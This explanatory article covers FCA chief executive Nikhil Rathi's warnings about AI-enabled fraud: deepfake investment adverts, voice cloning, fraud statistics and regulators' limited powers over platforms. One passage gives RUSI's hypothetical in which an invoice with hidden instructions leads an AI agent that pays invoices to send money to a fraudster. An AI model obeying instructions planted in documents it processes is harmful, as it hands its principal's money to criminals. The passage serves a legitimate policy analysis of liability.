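# Nikhil Rathi's warnings on AI-enabled fraud, deepfakes and scams

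## Nikhil Rathi, the FCA and how AI is used in investment scams

Nikhil Rathi is the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms in the United Kingdom treat their customers and behave in markets. Since July 2023 he has warned that artificial intelligence (AI) makes fraud and cyber attacks larger in scale and more effective. He wants financial firms to spend more on their defences, and he wants online platforms to keep criminals off their services. He also sees a role for consumers, whom he called "the first true line of defence" in *Working together against financial crime* (2026). Much of this concerns AI-enabled fraud, in which criminals use AI to create the deception, choose the target or make the approach.

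Rathi became head of the FCA on 1 October 2020. He had previously run London Stock Exchange plc, and until 2014 he worked at the Treasury, where his last post was director of financial services, according to the Bank of England's short biography, *Nikhil Rathi*. HM Treasury (2025) has reappointed him for a second five-year term, to September 2030, and says the FCA regulates the conduct of around 42,000 firms. Lyon (2026) notes in *Threats to financial system 'on steroids' after AI boom, FCA chief warns* that no earlier head of the FCA has served two terms.

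### What the FCA can do, and where its powers stop

The FCA says in *Quantum Wealth Management*, one of its public warnings, that almost every firm or person that carries out or promotes financial services in the UK needs its authorisation or registration. A financial promotion is an invitation or inducement to invest or to use a financial service. Under section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, only an authorised firm may make one, unless an authorised firm has approved it or an exemption applies. Breaking this rule is a crime, whether an unauthorised seller advertises with a fake celebrity or with plain text.

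The FCA can reject applicants before they start trading, publish warnings about named firms or websites, and fine the firms it regulates. Rathi (2024), speaking at Imperial College London, cited a fine of nearly £49m on an institution that had mishandled the outsourcing risk in an IT upgrade. Unauthorised scammers are harder to reach because the FCA has to find them and take them to court, where a conviction for illegal promotion can bring a fine or up to two years in prison. In May 2026 Rathi described a week of action against finfluencers, the social media personalities who promote financial products. It involved 17 regulators from 14 countries and resulted in one guilty plea for illegal promotions, nearly 40 warnings and over 100 account takedown requests.

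The FCA can request takedowns but cannot enforce them, as Rathi explained in a letter that the House of Commons Treasury Committee published in July 2025. Beyond the Vote (2025), a digest of parliamentary papers, quotes the letter: "We do not have powers to require social media platforms to remove content."

He had described the general limit two years earlier, in *Our emerging regulatory approach to Big Tech and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The FCA "does not regulate technology", he said, but it does regulate "the effect on – and use of – tech in financial services". (The FCA publishes his speeches as drafted, so the words he delivered may differ.) The FCA can therefore hold a bank to account for how it uses an AI model, or for weak defences against criminals who use one, but it has no such power over the company whose software made a fake video. Platforms' duties come from the Online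 Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces.

### Who is deceived and who pays

In the 2023 speech, Rathi mentioned a scam video of the money campaigner Martin Lewis and named "cyber fraud, cyber attacks and identity fraud" as further risks. These threats target different victims, and a defence against one may do nothing to stop another.

A deepfake is video, image or audio that someone has made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing what they did not. In an investment advert, it shows someone investors trust recommending a scheme, so that they send money to it. This is authorised payment fraud, because the victims make the payment themselves under a false belief. The investor bears the loss at first, but since October 2024 UK banks have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lloyds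 CEO Warns UK Online Fraud Cases Set to Worsen* (2025). A bank can therefore bear part of the loss from a scam advertised on a social network.

Voice cloning uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings. In an April 2025 speech, also published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described how criminals start with a short audio sample and use a model to reproduce the person's phrasing, tone and inflection. Sometimes they use the cloned voice to deceive a relative. On an FCA podcast, Emad Aladhal of the FCA gave the example of a parent who answers a call from what sounds like a son in trouble who needs money.

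A cloned voice can also fool a business. Coyle (2026), in *Warnings of new scam that uses an AI clone*, reported that National Trading Standards, a UK consumer protection body, had uncovered a scheme in which criminals rang people with a fake "lifestyle survey" to collect their personal, health and financial details. The criminals then used a clone of the person's voice to set up direct debits without the account holder's consent, deceiving whoever took the instruction. They targeted older people, according to Friends Against Scams' *New AI voice cloning scam to look out for*.

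In identity fraud against a bank, a criminal poses as a real customer, or invents one, and uses forged documents or a faked face to get past the bank's checks and open an account or take out a loan. The bank usually loses what it lent, and a person whose identity the criminal used may have to clear up the debt. Investment scams can supply the documents and images used in this kind of fraud. One victim in Which?'s *Investment scams surge* sent a fake trading site called KnightPips her driving licence, proof of address and a video selfie, all of which a genuine firm might ask a new customer for.

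A cyber attack can succeed without deceiving anyone. An attacker can break in through a weakness in a firm's software. The firm then pays for repairs and loses business, and its customers may lose access to their accounts or control of their data. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), Rathi said that more capable models might help both firms and attackers find such weaknesses. Cyber attacks and fraud do overlap, since many break-ins begin when an employee trusts a fraudulent email.

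Of these four, voice cloning has the weakest connection to Rathi. He does not mention it in any of five speeches on technology, scams or financial crime between July 2023 and June 2026: the four already cited and *Resilient futures* (2025). He also does not say in them that AI makes fraud cheaper to commit. He did say in June 2026 that AI "lowers barriers to entry", but he was talking about new firms that compete with established ones. These speeches are prepared texts and do not show what he may have told MPs or interviewers.

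The argument about cost comes from people other than Rathi. In a text the Federal Reserve (2025) published, Barr warned of what would follow if deepfake technology became cheaper and more widely available to criminals while detection failed to keep pace. Within the FCA, Sheree Howard, its executive director of authorisations, came closest to making this argument. She said in November 2026 that AI makes online scams easier to create and harder to identify, in a statement that appears in Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise*. Easier probably means cheaper, but she did not mention cost.

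Press reports of Rathi's speeches also need some care. In *FCA warns financial services firms over AI fraud amid regulation discussions*, Neville reported that Rathi had warned in 2023 that the FCA "would be forced to take action" against AI-based fraud. The drafted speech contains a promise of "a robust line" but no such threat. In October 2026, Lyon reported Rathi as saying that the rise of AI had put risks to the financial system "on steroids". In the words Lyon quotes, Rathi blamed "fast-emerging technologies" and did not single out AI.

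### The Martin Lewis video of July 2023

Lewis founded the consumer finance site MoneySavingExpert.com and appears regularly on ITV's *This Morning*. He never does adverts, so people who know this can tell that any advert with his face in it is fake. *Warning over new 'deepfake' Martin Lewis video scam* reports that on 6 July 2023 he warned on Twitter about what he called the first deepfake video scam he had seen with himself in it, and said that government and regulators "must step up".

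*WARNING* (Shaw and Lekarski, 2023), published on Lewis's own site the next day, described the video. In it, Lewis seems to be sitting in his office, above a caption resembling *This Morning*'s branding, and talks about "Quantum AI", supposedly a new Elon Musk project. The fake Lewis claims that Musk has already invested more than $3 billion and that no project has ever offered British residents such an opportunity. The picture glitches a little, but Kate Garraway, who interviewed the real Lewis on *Good Morning Britain* on 7 July, pointed out that viewers are used to glitches from video calls.

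In that interview Lewis called the video "an absolutely terrifying development" and predicted that scammers would be able to fake a whole interview within a year or two. But he directed most of his anger at the platforms and the government. He told viewers that every time one of these adverts appears, a big technology firm is taking money to promote it. He had sued Facebook over scam adverts in 2018 and won a £3 million settlement for charity in 2019, but the Online Safety Bill, which he had campaigned for, had not yet passed.

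Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Shaw and Lekarski that it does not allow such adverts, and that its teams had "proactively removed" the original and taken down copycats. Presumably "proactively" means before anyone complained to Meta, since people had already seen the video and it had reached Lewis through Twitter. Rathi cited the video in his speech on 12 July.

### From advert to payment

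The July 2023 reports cover the video but not what happened to people who followed it. The best account of that is *We exposed a global AI scam*, Ramsey's later investigation for the consumer group Which? into the same scheme. Ramsey saw 25 adverts for Quantum AI, in which Lewis, Musk, David Beckham, Richard Branson and BBC journalists appeared to praise it, and followed their links to 24 websites.

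The platform has the earliest chance to stop the scam, because it can vet the advertiser before accepting payment. Once the advert is running, removal depends on the platform detecting it and on users reporting it. The FCA can ask the platform to remove the advert but cannot require it to. These scams also appear outside Facebook and Instagram. One victim, whose account is in the AI Incident Database, saw a fake Lewis in a YouTube advert.

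A click leads to a website, usually a copy of a news outlet such as the BBC, the *Daily Mirror* or CNN, with a made-up article about the scheme and a form for a name, phone number and email address. The companies that register and host websites could stop the scam at this stage. Ramsey tried to get them to, with mixed results. Cloudflare, whose service hid the true location of 22 of the 24 sites, found that three violated its abuse policy. Six other hosts did not respond. Some of the domains went offline after Ramsey reported them to the companies that handled their registration.

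At this stage the FCA issues public warnings, each tied to a name or web address. By July 2025 it had warned the public about Quantum AI adverts, according to Caithness Business' *Investment Scams* (2025). On 11 August it issued a warning about one site, which IOSCO's international database of alerts lists as *quantum-trading-ai.net* (2025). Which?'s *Social media deepfakes promote sham Quantum AI investment scheme* found that the site behind a later batch of the adverts dates from 19 November 2025. Scammers can register a new, unlisted address for a small fee whenever the FCA warns about an old one.

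A victim has lost nothing before filling in the form, but can expect phone calls afterwards. Ramsey received dozens a day, sometimes with other callers audible in the background, which suggests a call centre. The callers described a system that uses AI to trade on the customer's behalf, and asked for an immediate first investment of £200 to £250. Most of the numbers were spoofed, meaning the fraudster chose the number that the phone displayed. Phone companies can block some of these calls, and the victim can hang up and check whether the firm has FCA authorisation.

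Scammers have prepared for that. When the KnightPips victim asked why the firm was not registered with the FCA, her contact said it couldn't be, because it traded in US dollars. Which? reports that he also warned her that if she rang her bank, it would probably say she shouldn't be doing this. A warning from the bank would then have sounded like something he had already explained.

The payment goes into a bank account that the criminals control, which the victim believes is a trading account. At this point the bank can intervene if it acts quickly. A man whom Ramsey calls Robert made two payments after being drawn in by a deepfake of Musk. His bank returned the first, of £219, because it was still pending, but he lost the second, of £250.

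These sums are small beside the average loss in investment fraud, which Rathi put at over £25,000 in May 2026, so most of the damage must usually come later, once the victim trusts the scheme. Another of Ramsey's interviewees, Balaram, watched his $250 appear to double within two days while callers pressed him for more. Age UK's *AI scams* describes the same pattern, in which small "profits" tempt people to add money and then they cannot withdraw any of it. Robert stopped when his callers wanted a further $400 before he could collect his earnings. The bank and the victim have another chance to stop at each of these later payments, when more is at stake than the first £250. After the loss, the fraudsters may return and offer to recover the money for a fee.

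Ramsey's evidence clearly shows only one use of AI, which was to put a trusted face and voice on the advert. The advert then produced a list of people to ring. The callers were apparently human and worked from a script, and the "AI" that supposedly did the trading was part of the lie.

Faking Lewis's face evidently still works. Surrey PCC's *Question EVERYTHING* cites figures from Action Fraud, then the national fraud reporting service, that put him first among the famous people fraudsters impersonated in November 2025. A year later, the FCA surveyed UK adults about fake investment promotions. Lewis was again the person named most often by those who thought they had seen one featuring a well-known person, Actuarial Post reports.

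## The claim that AI makes fraud worse, and what Rathi asks of financial firms

Rathi's July 2023 speech is mostly about large technology companies and the benefits of AI. Apart from the Lewis video, he gave fraud only a few sentences. He argued that cyber fraud, cyber attacks and identity fraud are growing in scale, sophistication and effectiveness, so financial firms must spend more on preventing fraud and on resilience, which is the ability to keep working through an attack or a technical failure. He also argued that the FCA can hold firms to this mostly with rules it already has.

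Rathi offered no figures for the growth, and he did not quite say that AI causes it. He listed these threats among the risks of AI, then said that as AI "is further adopted" the investment in defences "will have to accelerate at the same time". It is unclear whose adoption he meant. If he meant financial firms, a bank that installs AI should also budget for protection, but if he meant criminals, every firm has to spend more, even one that uses no AI. His later speeches suggest he meant criminals. In May 2026 he said that they are adopting new technology "at pace, and we have to keep up".

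In 2023 Rathi also listed among AI's benefits the ability to tackle fraud and money laundering faster, more accurately and at scale. So even if AI helps criminals a great deal, losses need not rise, because they also depend on how much it helps banks.

### The rules he relies on

Rathi named two sets of rules. The Consumer Duty, which came into force that month, requires firms to design products and services that aim to secure good outcomes for consumers. Firms must also be able to show that every part of their supply chain, from sales to digital infrastructure, delivers those outcomes. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes senior managers ultimately accountable for what their firm does.

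If a bank buys an AI system to screen payments for scams and the system misses an obvious pattern, the bank cannot simply blame the supplier, because the Duty covers the supply chain. One of the bank's senior managers also has to answer for the failure. As Rathi described them, neither set of rules mentions AI or sets an amount that a firm must spend on fraud prevention, and he named no amount himself.

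Rathi said these rules address "many of the issues that come with AI", and that the FCA would add new rules or guidance only where necessary. He left open whether users, firms or AI developers should be accountable when AI goes wrong, and what compensation customers should get. He also said a suggestion in Parliament for a separate accountability regime for the people who manage AI systems was an important part of the future debate.

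### How the claim grew in 2026

In a City of London speech in October 2025, *Hardwiring finance into national security*, Rathi (2025) argued for closer ties between finance and defence. In May 2026 he extended the idea to crime, calling financial crime a threat to national security. He described organised groups that combine fraud with money laundering, sanctions evasion and cyber crime, and said that some of the networks have links to people connected with foreign states. The UK government's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* also treats fraud as a challenge to national security. The case for treating fraud this way does not depend much on AI, because the "farms of people" abroad whom Rathi described would be a threat without it.

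In May, Rathi asked firms for information more than money. He said criminals exploit the gaps between institutions, where one firm does not know what another has seen. For example, a bank that receives stolen money may see nothing odd about the account, while the bank that sent it has a customer complaining of fraud. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act gives firms powers to share such information with each other, and Rathi was pleased that they were using them. The FCA also planned to share more, starting by putting over 5,000 intelligence records on the Police National Database by June. Similar work combining data from different sectors gave law enforcement over 100 intelligence reports in a year, according to the National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025/2026*.

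He also said "we won't be able to defend everything equally". The FCA's systems had processed over 52 million intelligence records, too many for its staff to follow every lead. It had agreed with the National Crime Agency on nine priorities for economic crime. His position was more modest than in 2023, when he asked for defences to keep pace with AI. He accepted that the FCA would sometimes choose wrongly, and he wanted the government to say how much financial crime matters relative to growth and innovation.

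In June, Rathi warned that frontier AI models, the most capable ones, could make cyber threats spread much faster because they could help attackers as well as firms find weaknesses. He told boards to map their dependence on outside suppliers, including the companies that provide AI models. Competition law can make rivals nervous about sharing information, so he also offered to be pragmatic about it where banks need to share intelligence to defend the whole system.

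In the same speech, Rathi said that 98% of the operational incidents reported to the FCA in the previous year related to technology and cyber issues. That category combines attacks with ordinary technical failures, such as a botched software update that locks customers out of their accounts. He did not say how many incidents there were, how many were attacks or whether AI played a part in any of them. The figure is a good reason to spend money on reliable systems, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AI has made cyber attacks worse.

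Rathi used his strongest language at the City Dinner on 22 October. "The threats to market integrity are as serious as I have seen them," he said, according to Lyon's report of the speech. The threats he described as "on steroids" were volatility, concentration risks, new forms of market abuse and cross-border financial crime, the only one of the four that includes fraud.

In the same speech, Rathi argued against relying on new rules. If policymaking is regulators' only reflex, he said, they will be "stuck chasing yesterday's market". He wanted regulation to focus on results and the FCA to use AI itself. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reports that AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while people would still make the difficult judgements. In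 June, however, Rathi had said that some areas would still need detailed rules.

### Fraud reports that mention AI

In a November 2026 press release carried by Actuarial Post, the FCA said that reports of investment fraud mentioning suspected use of AI rose from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26. That is an increase of 395%.

The City of London Police, who lead on fraud nationally, describe the same two numbers differently. They published the figures in the first annual assessment from Report Fraud, the national reporting service, and say the figures cover all reports in which victims identified AI as a factor, with investment fraud the largest group. The police version is more likely to be right, since they compile the data and the losses fit it better. Victims in the 956 reports lost £9.6 million, or about £10,000 per report. The FCA puts the average loss in investment fraud at £28,188,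 so 956 investment fraud cases at that average would have cost victims about £27 million.

RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a defence and security think tank, gives a different figure. It quotes the Report Fraud assessment as recording a 370% increase in reports where AI was "actively identified as an enabler to the fraud". Starting from 193, that would give about 907 reports, 49 fewer than the police number. The wording suggests a slightly narrower count, possibly one that leaves out hacking and other cyber crime, which the assessment also covers, though this is a guess. The 370% does not refer to investment fraud alone either, and the two percentages are close enough that the choice between them matters little.

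The low starting point matters more. When only 193 people in a year mention AI, a few hundred more reports produce an enormous percentage. Investment fraud as a whole produced 34,673 reports in the calendar year 2025, up 31% on 2024, and losses of £879.8 million, according to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026). Even if all 956 AI reports had concerned investment fraud, they would amount to less than 3% of that total. And a 31% rise means roughly 8,000 extra reports, of which the 763 could explain less than a tenth. (The periods differ by three months, so these are rough comparisons.)

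The count also depends on what victims notice. Someone who loses money to a convincing deepfake may never realise it was one, and a victim cannot know whether a scammer used a chatbot to write an email, so the count misses some AI scams. Other people will blame AI for scams that did not use it, which inflates the count, and more will do so as AI scams get more publicity. The count could therefore rise without any increase in AI fraud if more victims recognised AI or more wrongly blamed it.

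A change in the reporting system makes the comparison harder still. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud during 2025/26 and collects more useful information. The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases* reports that the number of hacked-account victims who reported a loss rose from 226 to 2,325, with 92% of those reports coming in the second half of the year, as the new service arrived. The police cautioned that part of the increase reflected better recording. They said this about hacked accounts, but a service that collects more detail would presumably also record more mentions of AI.

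Still, losses in the reports that mention AI grew much faster than fraud losses in general. The Record gives total reported fraud losses of £3.2 billion for 2025/26, up by more than a quarter. Losses in the reports that mention AI rose eightfold, from £1.2 million, so their share of the total went from about 0.05% to 0.3%.

The United States has a larger count but no trend yet, because the FBI first separated out AI in its figures for 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. AI's share was also larger there. It was largest in investment scams, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the losses for those.

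| Measure | Linked to AI | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK reported fraud losses, 2025/26 | £9.6m | £3.2bn | 0.3% |
| Complaints to the FBI, 2025 | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% |
| Losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | $893m | $20.9bn | 4.3% |
| Investment scam losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | $632m | $8.6bn | 7.3% |

The FBI said its AI figures could be too low, and the same is probably true of the British figures. Nobody can work out the true share from reports like these, and a fivefold rise in mentions of AI does not mean a fivefold rise in its use.

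Tennant reports in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* that banks and other payment firms recorded more than 4 million fraud cases in 2025, up 11% on the year before, and that investment scam losses rose by 40%. Tennant attributes the growth largely to AI, but the industry totals cannot confirm this because they do not separate scams that used AI from scams that didn't.

### Whether AI makes scams cheaper or more convincing

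Intelligence assessments support Rathi's claim better than the counts do, because they cover how criminals work. The National Assessment Centre (2026), part of the National Crime Agency, judges it highly likely that language models are helping to drive significant growth in the volume and sophistication of phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up their details. Criminals use these models alongside "phishing kits", ready-made tools they can buy or rent online. The assessment also describes a case from February 2024, in which a finance worker transferred £20 million after a virtual meeting with deepfakes of colleagues.

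The claims about sophistication and scale therefore have some support. But the National Assessment Centre also says that criminals currently use generative AI to improve existing frauds, not to create entirely new ones. It adds that phishing kits, stolen data and cheap internet calls that appear to come from another country have also made fraud easier. These would lower the cost of fraud even if criminals had no AI.

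AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, according to INTERPOL's 2026 assessment, which Zawya's *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442bln in 2025* summarises. AI probably isn't the only reason for the difference. The gangs that adopt AI first may also have more staff, better lists of victims and more practice at moving money, so they might earn more than their rivals even without it. The figure also doesn't show whether AI made the scams cheaper to run or persuaded more people to pay. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the same scam with and without AI, on similar people, and count both the costs and the victims.

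The evidence supports Rathi's claim that AI makes fraud worse, but the size of the effect is unknown. This justifies some extra spending on defences, though the evidence doesn't show how much.

### How prepared firms are

Only 7% of the fraud specialists surveyed for the *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* said their organisations were more than moderately prepared to detect or prevent AI-powered fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners ran the survey with SAS, which sells anti-fraud software and so benefits when organisations feel unprepared. The responses are also self-assessments, and the survey was not limited to financial firms or to the UK.

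Retail Banker International's *Deepfake fraud surges, governance lags* reports that 55% of respondents to the same survey expected their anti-fraud technology budgets to grow over the next two years. But 84% called financial restrictions a major or moderate obstacle, and only 16% were using generative AI against fraud. This is roughly what one would expect if Rathi's request were reasonable but expensive. UK banks have a further reason to spend because they have a duty to refund scam victims.

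Spending on fraud prevention can pay for itself. Organisations that use the National Fraud Database, run by the fraud prevention service Cifas, prevented an estimated £2.4 billion of losses in 2025, according to FinTech Global's *UK fraud hits record high as AI accelerates crime*. They also recorded over 444,000 cases that year, the most ever. Prevented losses are hard to estimate because the figure depends on an assumption about how much criminals would have taken.

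### Whether the existing rules are enough

MPs are the most prominent critics of the FCA's approach. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see approach" and "not doing enough" to manage the risks (Sagar, *Regulators and govt are 'not doing enough' to manage AI risks*, 2026). By then, 75% of UK financial firms were using AI. SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026) lists increased fraud among the consumer harms the committee identified, along with opaque decisions and unregulated advice from chatbots.

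Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* lists the committee's three recommendations. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the consumer protection and accountability rules apply to firms' use of AI. It asked the FCA and the Bank to run stress tests for market shocks driven by AI. It also asked the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties, which would let regulators set standards for the services they provide to the financial sector. The Treasury decides on designation, so the FCA cannot be blamed for a delay.

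The FCA answers that its rulebook is already flexible enough to apply to AI. A broad duty to secure good outcomes also covers new kinds of scam, so it won't go out of date as quickly as a rule about a particular kind of deepfake would. In June Rathi went further, saying that "Legislation will never keep up". He gave the example of Buy Now Pay Later lending, which took about six years to come under FCA regulation, and said the FCA had intervened without waiting for that.

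This is a good reply to anyone who wants a new AI law, but the committee had asked the FCA for guidance on the law it already applies. A regulator can write guidance far faster than Parliament can legislate, and without guidance firms have to guess what a broad duty requires. Rathi seems to have accepted some of this. He promised a publication on good and poor AI practice later in 2026, which is close to what the committee wanted. The FCA had also launched the Mills Review of AI in retail financial services in January. In *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, Salem (2026) saw the review as a move away from a hands-off approach to AI agents that make financial decisions.

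However, much of the committee's criticism concerns how firms use AI, and clearer guidance on that would do little to stop criminals who use it. Mistry (2026), in *Is the FCA underestimating the AI fraud threat?*, addresses criminals more directly, arguing that AI is making fraud too fast for regulation to prevent. Mistry has long worked for Trend Micro, which sells security software and stands to gain if firms conclude that regulators cannot protect them. Rathi might well agree that regulation is too slow, since that is one of his reasons for asking firms to act before new rules arrive.

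A hypothetical case from RUSI is the best evidence of a gap in the rules, and neither the committee's guidance nor faster supervision would obviously fix it. A small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use different bank details, and the agent pays. The bank must promptly refund a payment that the business did not authorise, but it can argue that the business consented by giving the agent authority to pay invoices. The other route to a refund covers authorised payments where a fraudster has deceived "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software, so the business could be refused a refund by both routes.

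These are payment rules, and a court or regulator might still interpret them generously. But the example raises the question Rathi left open in 2023 of whether the user, the firm or the AI developer should bear the loss. In June 2026 he said that accountability for regulated activities "must remain clear", but it isn't yet clear for payments like this one.

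## The case for making online platforms stop scam adverts

By the time a bank can question a payment, its customer has often spent days talking to the fraudster. Rathi therefore wants online platforms to stop scam adverts before anyone sees them. Put together from his speeches and his evidence to MPs, the argument goes like this:

1. Much investment fraud starts on online platforms.
2. The platforms could stop far more of it than they do.
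3. The FCA cannot compel them to.
4. They should therefore act now, and the law should require them to.

Rathi is blunt about what platforms should do but much more careful about the law.

### What Rathi told MPs

When Rathi gave evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 10 June 2025, the MP Lola McEvoy asked whether he would like Ofcom's next codes to give platforms stronger guidance on taking down fraud. "I think they know what to do," he replied. "I don't think they need guidance" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, official transcript, 2025).

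Another MP, John Grady, asked whether the FCA needed more powers against financial crime. Rathi said they "would, of course, be beneficial", but he hesitated to argue for them because Parliament had debated the matter so recently. He said his job was to implement the Online Safety Act and not necessarily to reopen the debate. Seers and Gerace (2025), in *Powers over tech platforms could ease UK fraud fight, financial regulator says*, took him to mean powers to force platforms to act. That reading is reasonable because Grady had just complained about Meta, but his question covered all of the FCA's work on financial crime.

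He also credited some technology firms with investing heavily, and said the FCA had seen significant improvements once they decided to act. But he complained that new accounts appeared on Meta's platforms with almost the same content the FCA had just asked the company to remove. FCA staff then had to search for the copies, although Meta was far better equipped to find them.

He made the same complaint in March 2026, in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), where he said the FCA had to "play whack-a-mole". He said some of the largest platforms, but not all of them, prevented removed promotions from reappearing. He was sharper in May, when he told big tech that it "cannot sit on the sidelines as online investment fraud continues to rise". In July his colleague Steve Smart, who leads the FCA's work on financial crime, called on technology firms to "step up now" in a statement published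 by Ofcom (2026).

### How much fraud starts with an advert

Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026) cites an analysis by UK Finance, the banks' trade body, which found that 96% of investment scams begin online. But UK Finance counts email, ordinary websites and dating apps as online, so the figure doesn't show how many scams begin on social media. Banks also have an interest in where scams are said to start, because they pay most of the refunds. In Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain*, an FCA spokesperson made the narrower claim that over half of "some scams" originate on Meta's platforms.

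In a 2023 Ofcom survey, 20% of scam victims said the scammer had reached them through an advert, which made adverts the second most common online route after targeted messages. In a 2020 European Commission survey, online adverts accounted for 11% of all scam experiences. Neither survey separated adverts that platforms were paid to show from other kinds of promotion, and most fraud data doesn't either.

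Ofcom estimates that between 181,000 and 202,000 people in the UK lose a total of over £200 million to paid-for scam adverts each year, or a little over £1,000 each. Ofcom says it chose cautious assumptions, and the true number may be much higher because victims report so little fraud. Some victims may also forget the advert and remember only the messages or calls that followed.

Much fraud would remain even if platforms blocked every paid-for scam advert. But £200 million a year is a large loss, and the adverts behind it run through a small number of companies that approve each advertiser and take its money.

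### The FCA's review of Meta

In 2022 Meta voluntarily committed to letting only FCA-authorised firms run adverts for financial services in the UK. When the FCA later checked how well this was working, it found 1,052 adverts on Meta's platforms in one week in November 2025 for currency trading and contracts for difference, from advertisers it had not authorised to promote them, Reuters reported. A contract for difference is a bet on whether a price will rise or fall, and the customer can lose far more than the initial stake.

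The FCA had already flagged the advertisers behind 56% of these adverts (about 589) to Meta, so Meta didn't need to judge whether a video was fake or a promised return was plausible. Keeping those advertisers off its platforms would have prevented more than half of the adverts. The FCA repeated the exercise for a week in December and again found that a small number of repeat offenders had placed most of the illegal adverts, according to a person familiar with its work.

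The review covered only two kinds of product on one company's platforms. The FCA chose Meta because it carries a disproportionate share of suspicious financial adverts, so the results are weak evidence about Google or TikTok. Reuters could not find out how many currency and contract-for-difference adverts Meta carried in total, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate. Unauthorised adverts are illegal but not necessarily scams, since some could come from real overseas brokers that lack UK permission.

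The review also does not show how many of the adverts used AI. The FCA looked at who placed them, not how they were made, and some of the 1,052 may have been plain text. The takedown delays and the test advert described below do not measure AI use either. They are evidence about platforms' controls, and would reflect just as badly on the platforms if deepfakes did not exist.

Meta's spokesperson, Ryan Daniels, told Reuters that the company fights scams aggressively and acts on the vast majority of reports within days. He said any suggestion that it ignores the FCA's reports "misrepresents our ongoing efforts to protect people". Meta added that advertisers of financial services in Britain must have FCA authorisation and are responsible for obeying the law. In these replies, Meta mostly addressed how fast it responds to reports. It didn't explain why advertisers the FCA had already reported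 could still buy adverts.

The campaign group Reset Tech looked at 2,913 adverts that mentioned Barclays, HSBC or Revolut over two weeks and judged 51.1% to be likely scams. Meta called the group's criteria subjective and unreliable, and Reuters couldn't verify the findings. The FCA's review is better evidence because authorisation is a matter of record.

### One advert in two countries

Reuters also ran its own small test. A reporter created a Facebook advert promising returns of 10% a week and tried to run it in Britain and Australia. In both countries, Meta asked whether the advert was for financial services, and the reporter left the box unticked, as a scammer would. Meta let the advert run in Britain but blocked it in Australia, where it asked for proof of authorisation from the country's financial regulator.

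Australia can fine a platform up to A$50 million for failing to detect scams, while Britain had no penalty in force for paid-for scam adverts. A single advert is not enough to show that the threat of a fine made the difference, because Meta's systems might have treated a second one differently. Reuters also withdrew the British advert soon after approval, before any later check could catch it.

Meta said it had caught the Australian advert because of improvements to its verification process in that country. So it had a check that could spot an undeclared financial advert, but the check either wasn't operating in Britain or didn't work there. This supports Rathi's view that platforms know what to do.

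Ofcom gives economic reasons why a platform might not stop scam adverts unless it has to. Users bear most of the cost of a scam advert, while the platform earns money from showing it. Checking advertisers costs money and puts some of them off. Google and Meta dominate the UK market, so they have less to fear from a competitor with fewer scam adverts. A platform loses users' trust if it carries too many scams, but Ofcom thinks this may be too weak an incentive. Martin Lewis made a similar point to Reuters, calling it "a financial problem".

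Meta has made some progress without a legal duty. It said verified advertisers provided 70% of its worldwide advertising revenue in 2025, up from 55% at the end of 2024. That leaves 30% from advertisers it had not verified.

### Takedown requests and finfluencers

In Rathi's letter to the committee about takedowns, the FCA (2025) also explained why it relies on requests to platforms. A criminal case can take several years to reach court, so the FCA usually publishes an alert and asks the platform to remove the content, pointing out how it breaks the platform's own terms and UK law.

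During a week of action against finfluencers in October 2024, the FCA interviewed 20 people under caution and issued 38 alerts about social media accounts, according to News Sniffer's *Meta slowest to remove scam content, says City watchdog*. Lucy Castledine, the FCA's director of consumer investments, told the Treasury Committee in its *Oral evidence* (2025) on finfluencers that platforms acted on nearly 100% of the FCA's requests, but that Meta took up to six weeks while others were faster.

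Meta called this "an isolated incident" that had delayed a small number of reports, in a letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Meta on delays to compliance reported by the FCA* (2025). Meta said its median turnaround for FCA reports between January 2024 and April 2025, including the delayed ones, was under three days. The two accounts can both be true, because a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and a batch of requests in one bad week would barely change it. The committee wrote back in July that Meta had failed to answer its requests for data, as CMS's *TSC* (2025) records.

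Smart told the Treasury Committee that by March 2026 Meta was removing content within about 24 hours, and he gave the MPs some of the credit. This is the best evidence that public pressure can work without a new law. However, the FCA had found the repeat offenders only a few months earlier, and Smart said the real problem was still getting platforms to find scams themselves. Pressure seems to have made Meta quicker to remove what the FCA found, but to have done little to prevent new scam adverts.

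Many finfluencer promotions aren't paid-for adverts. Castledine said the major platforms had adopted policies restricting paid-for financial adverts to authorised firms, and that the FCA then saw more unpaid promotion. "When you squeeze in one area, content will move elsewhere," she said. A law that covered only adverts would have the same weakness, because promoters could switch to unpaid posts.

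### The gap in the Online Safety Act

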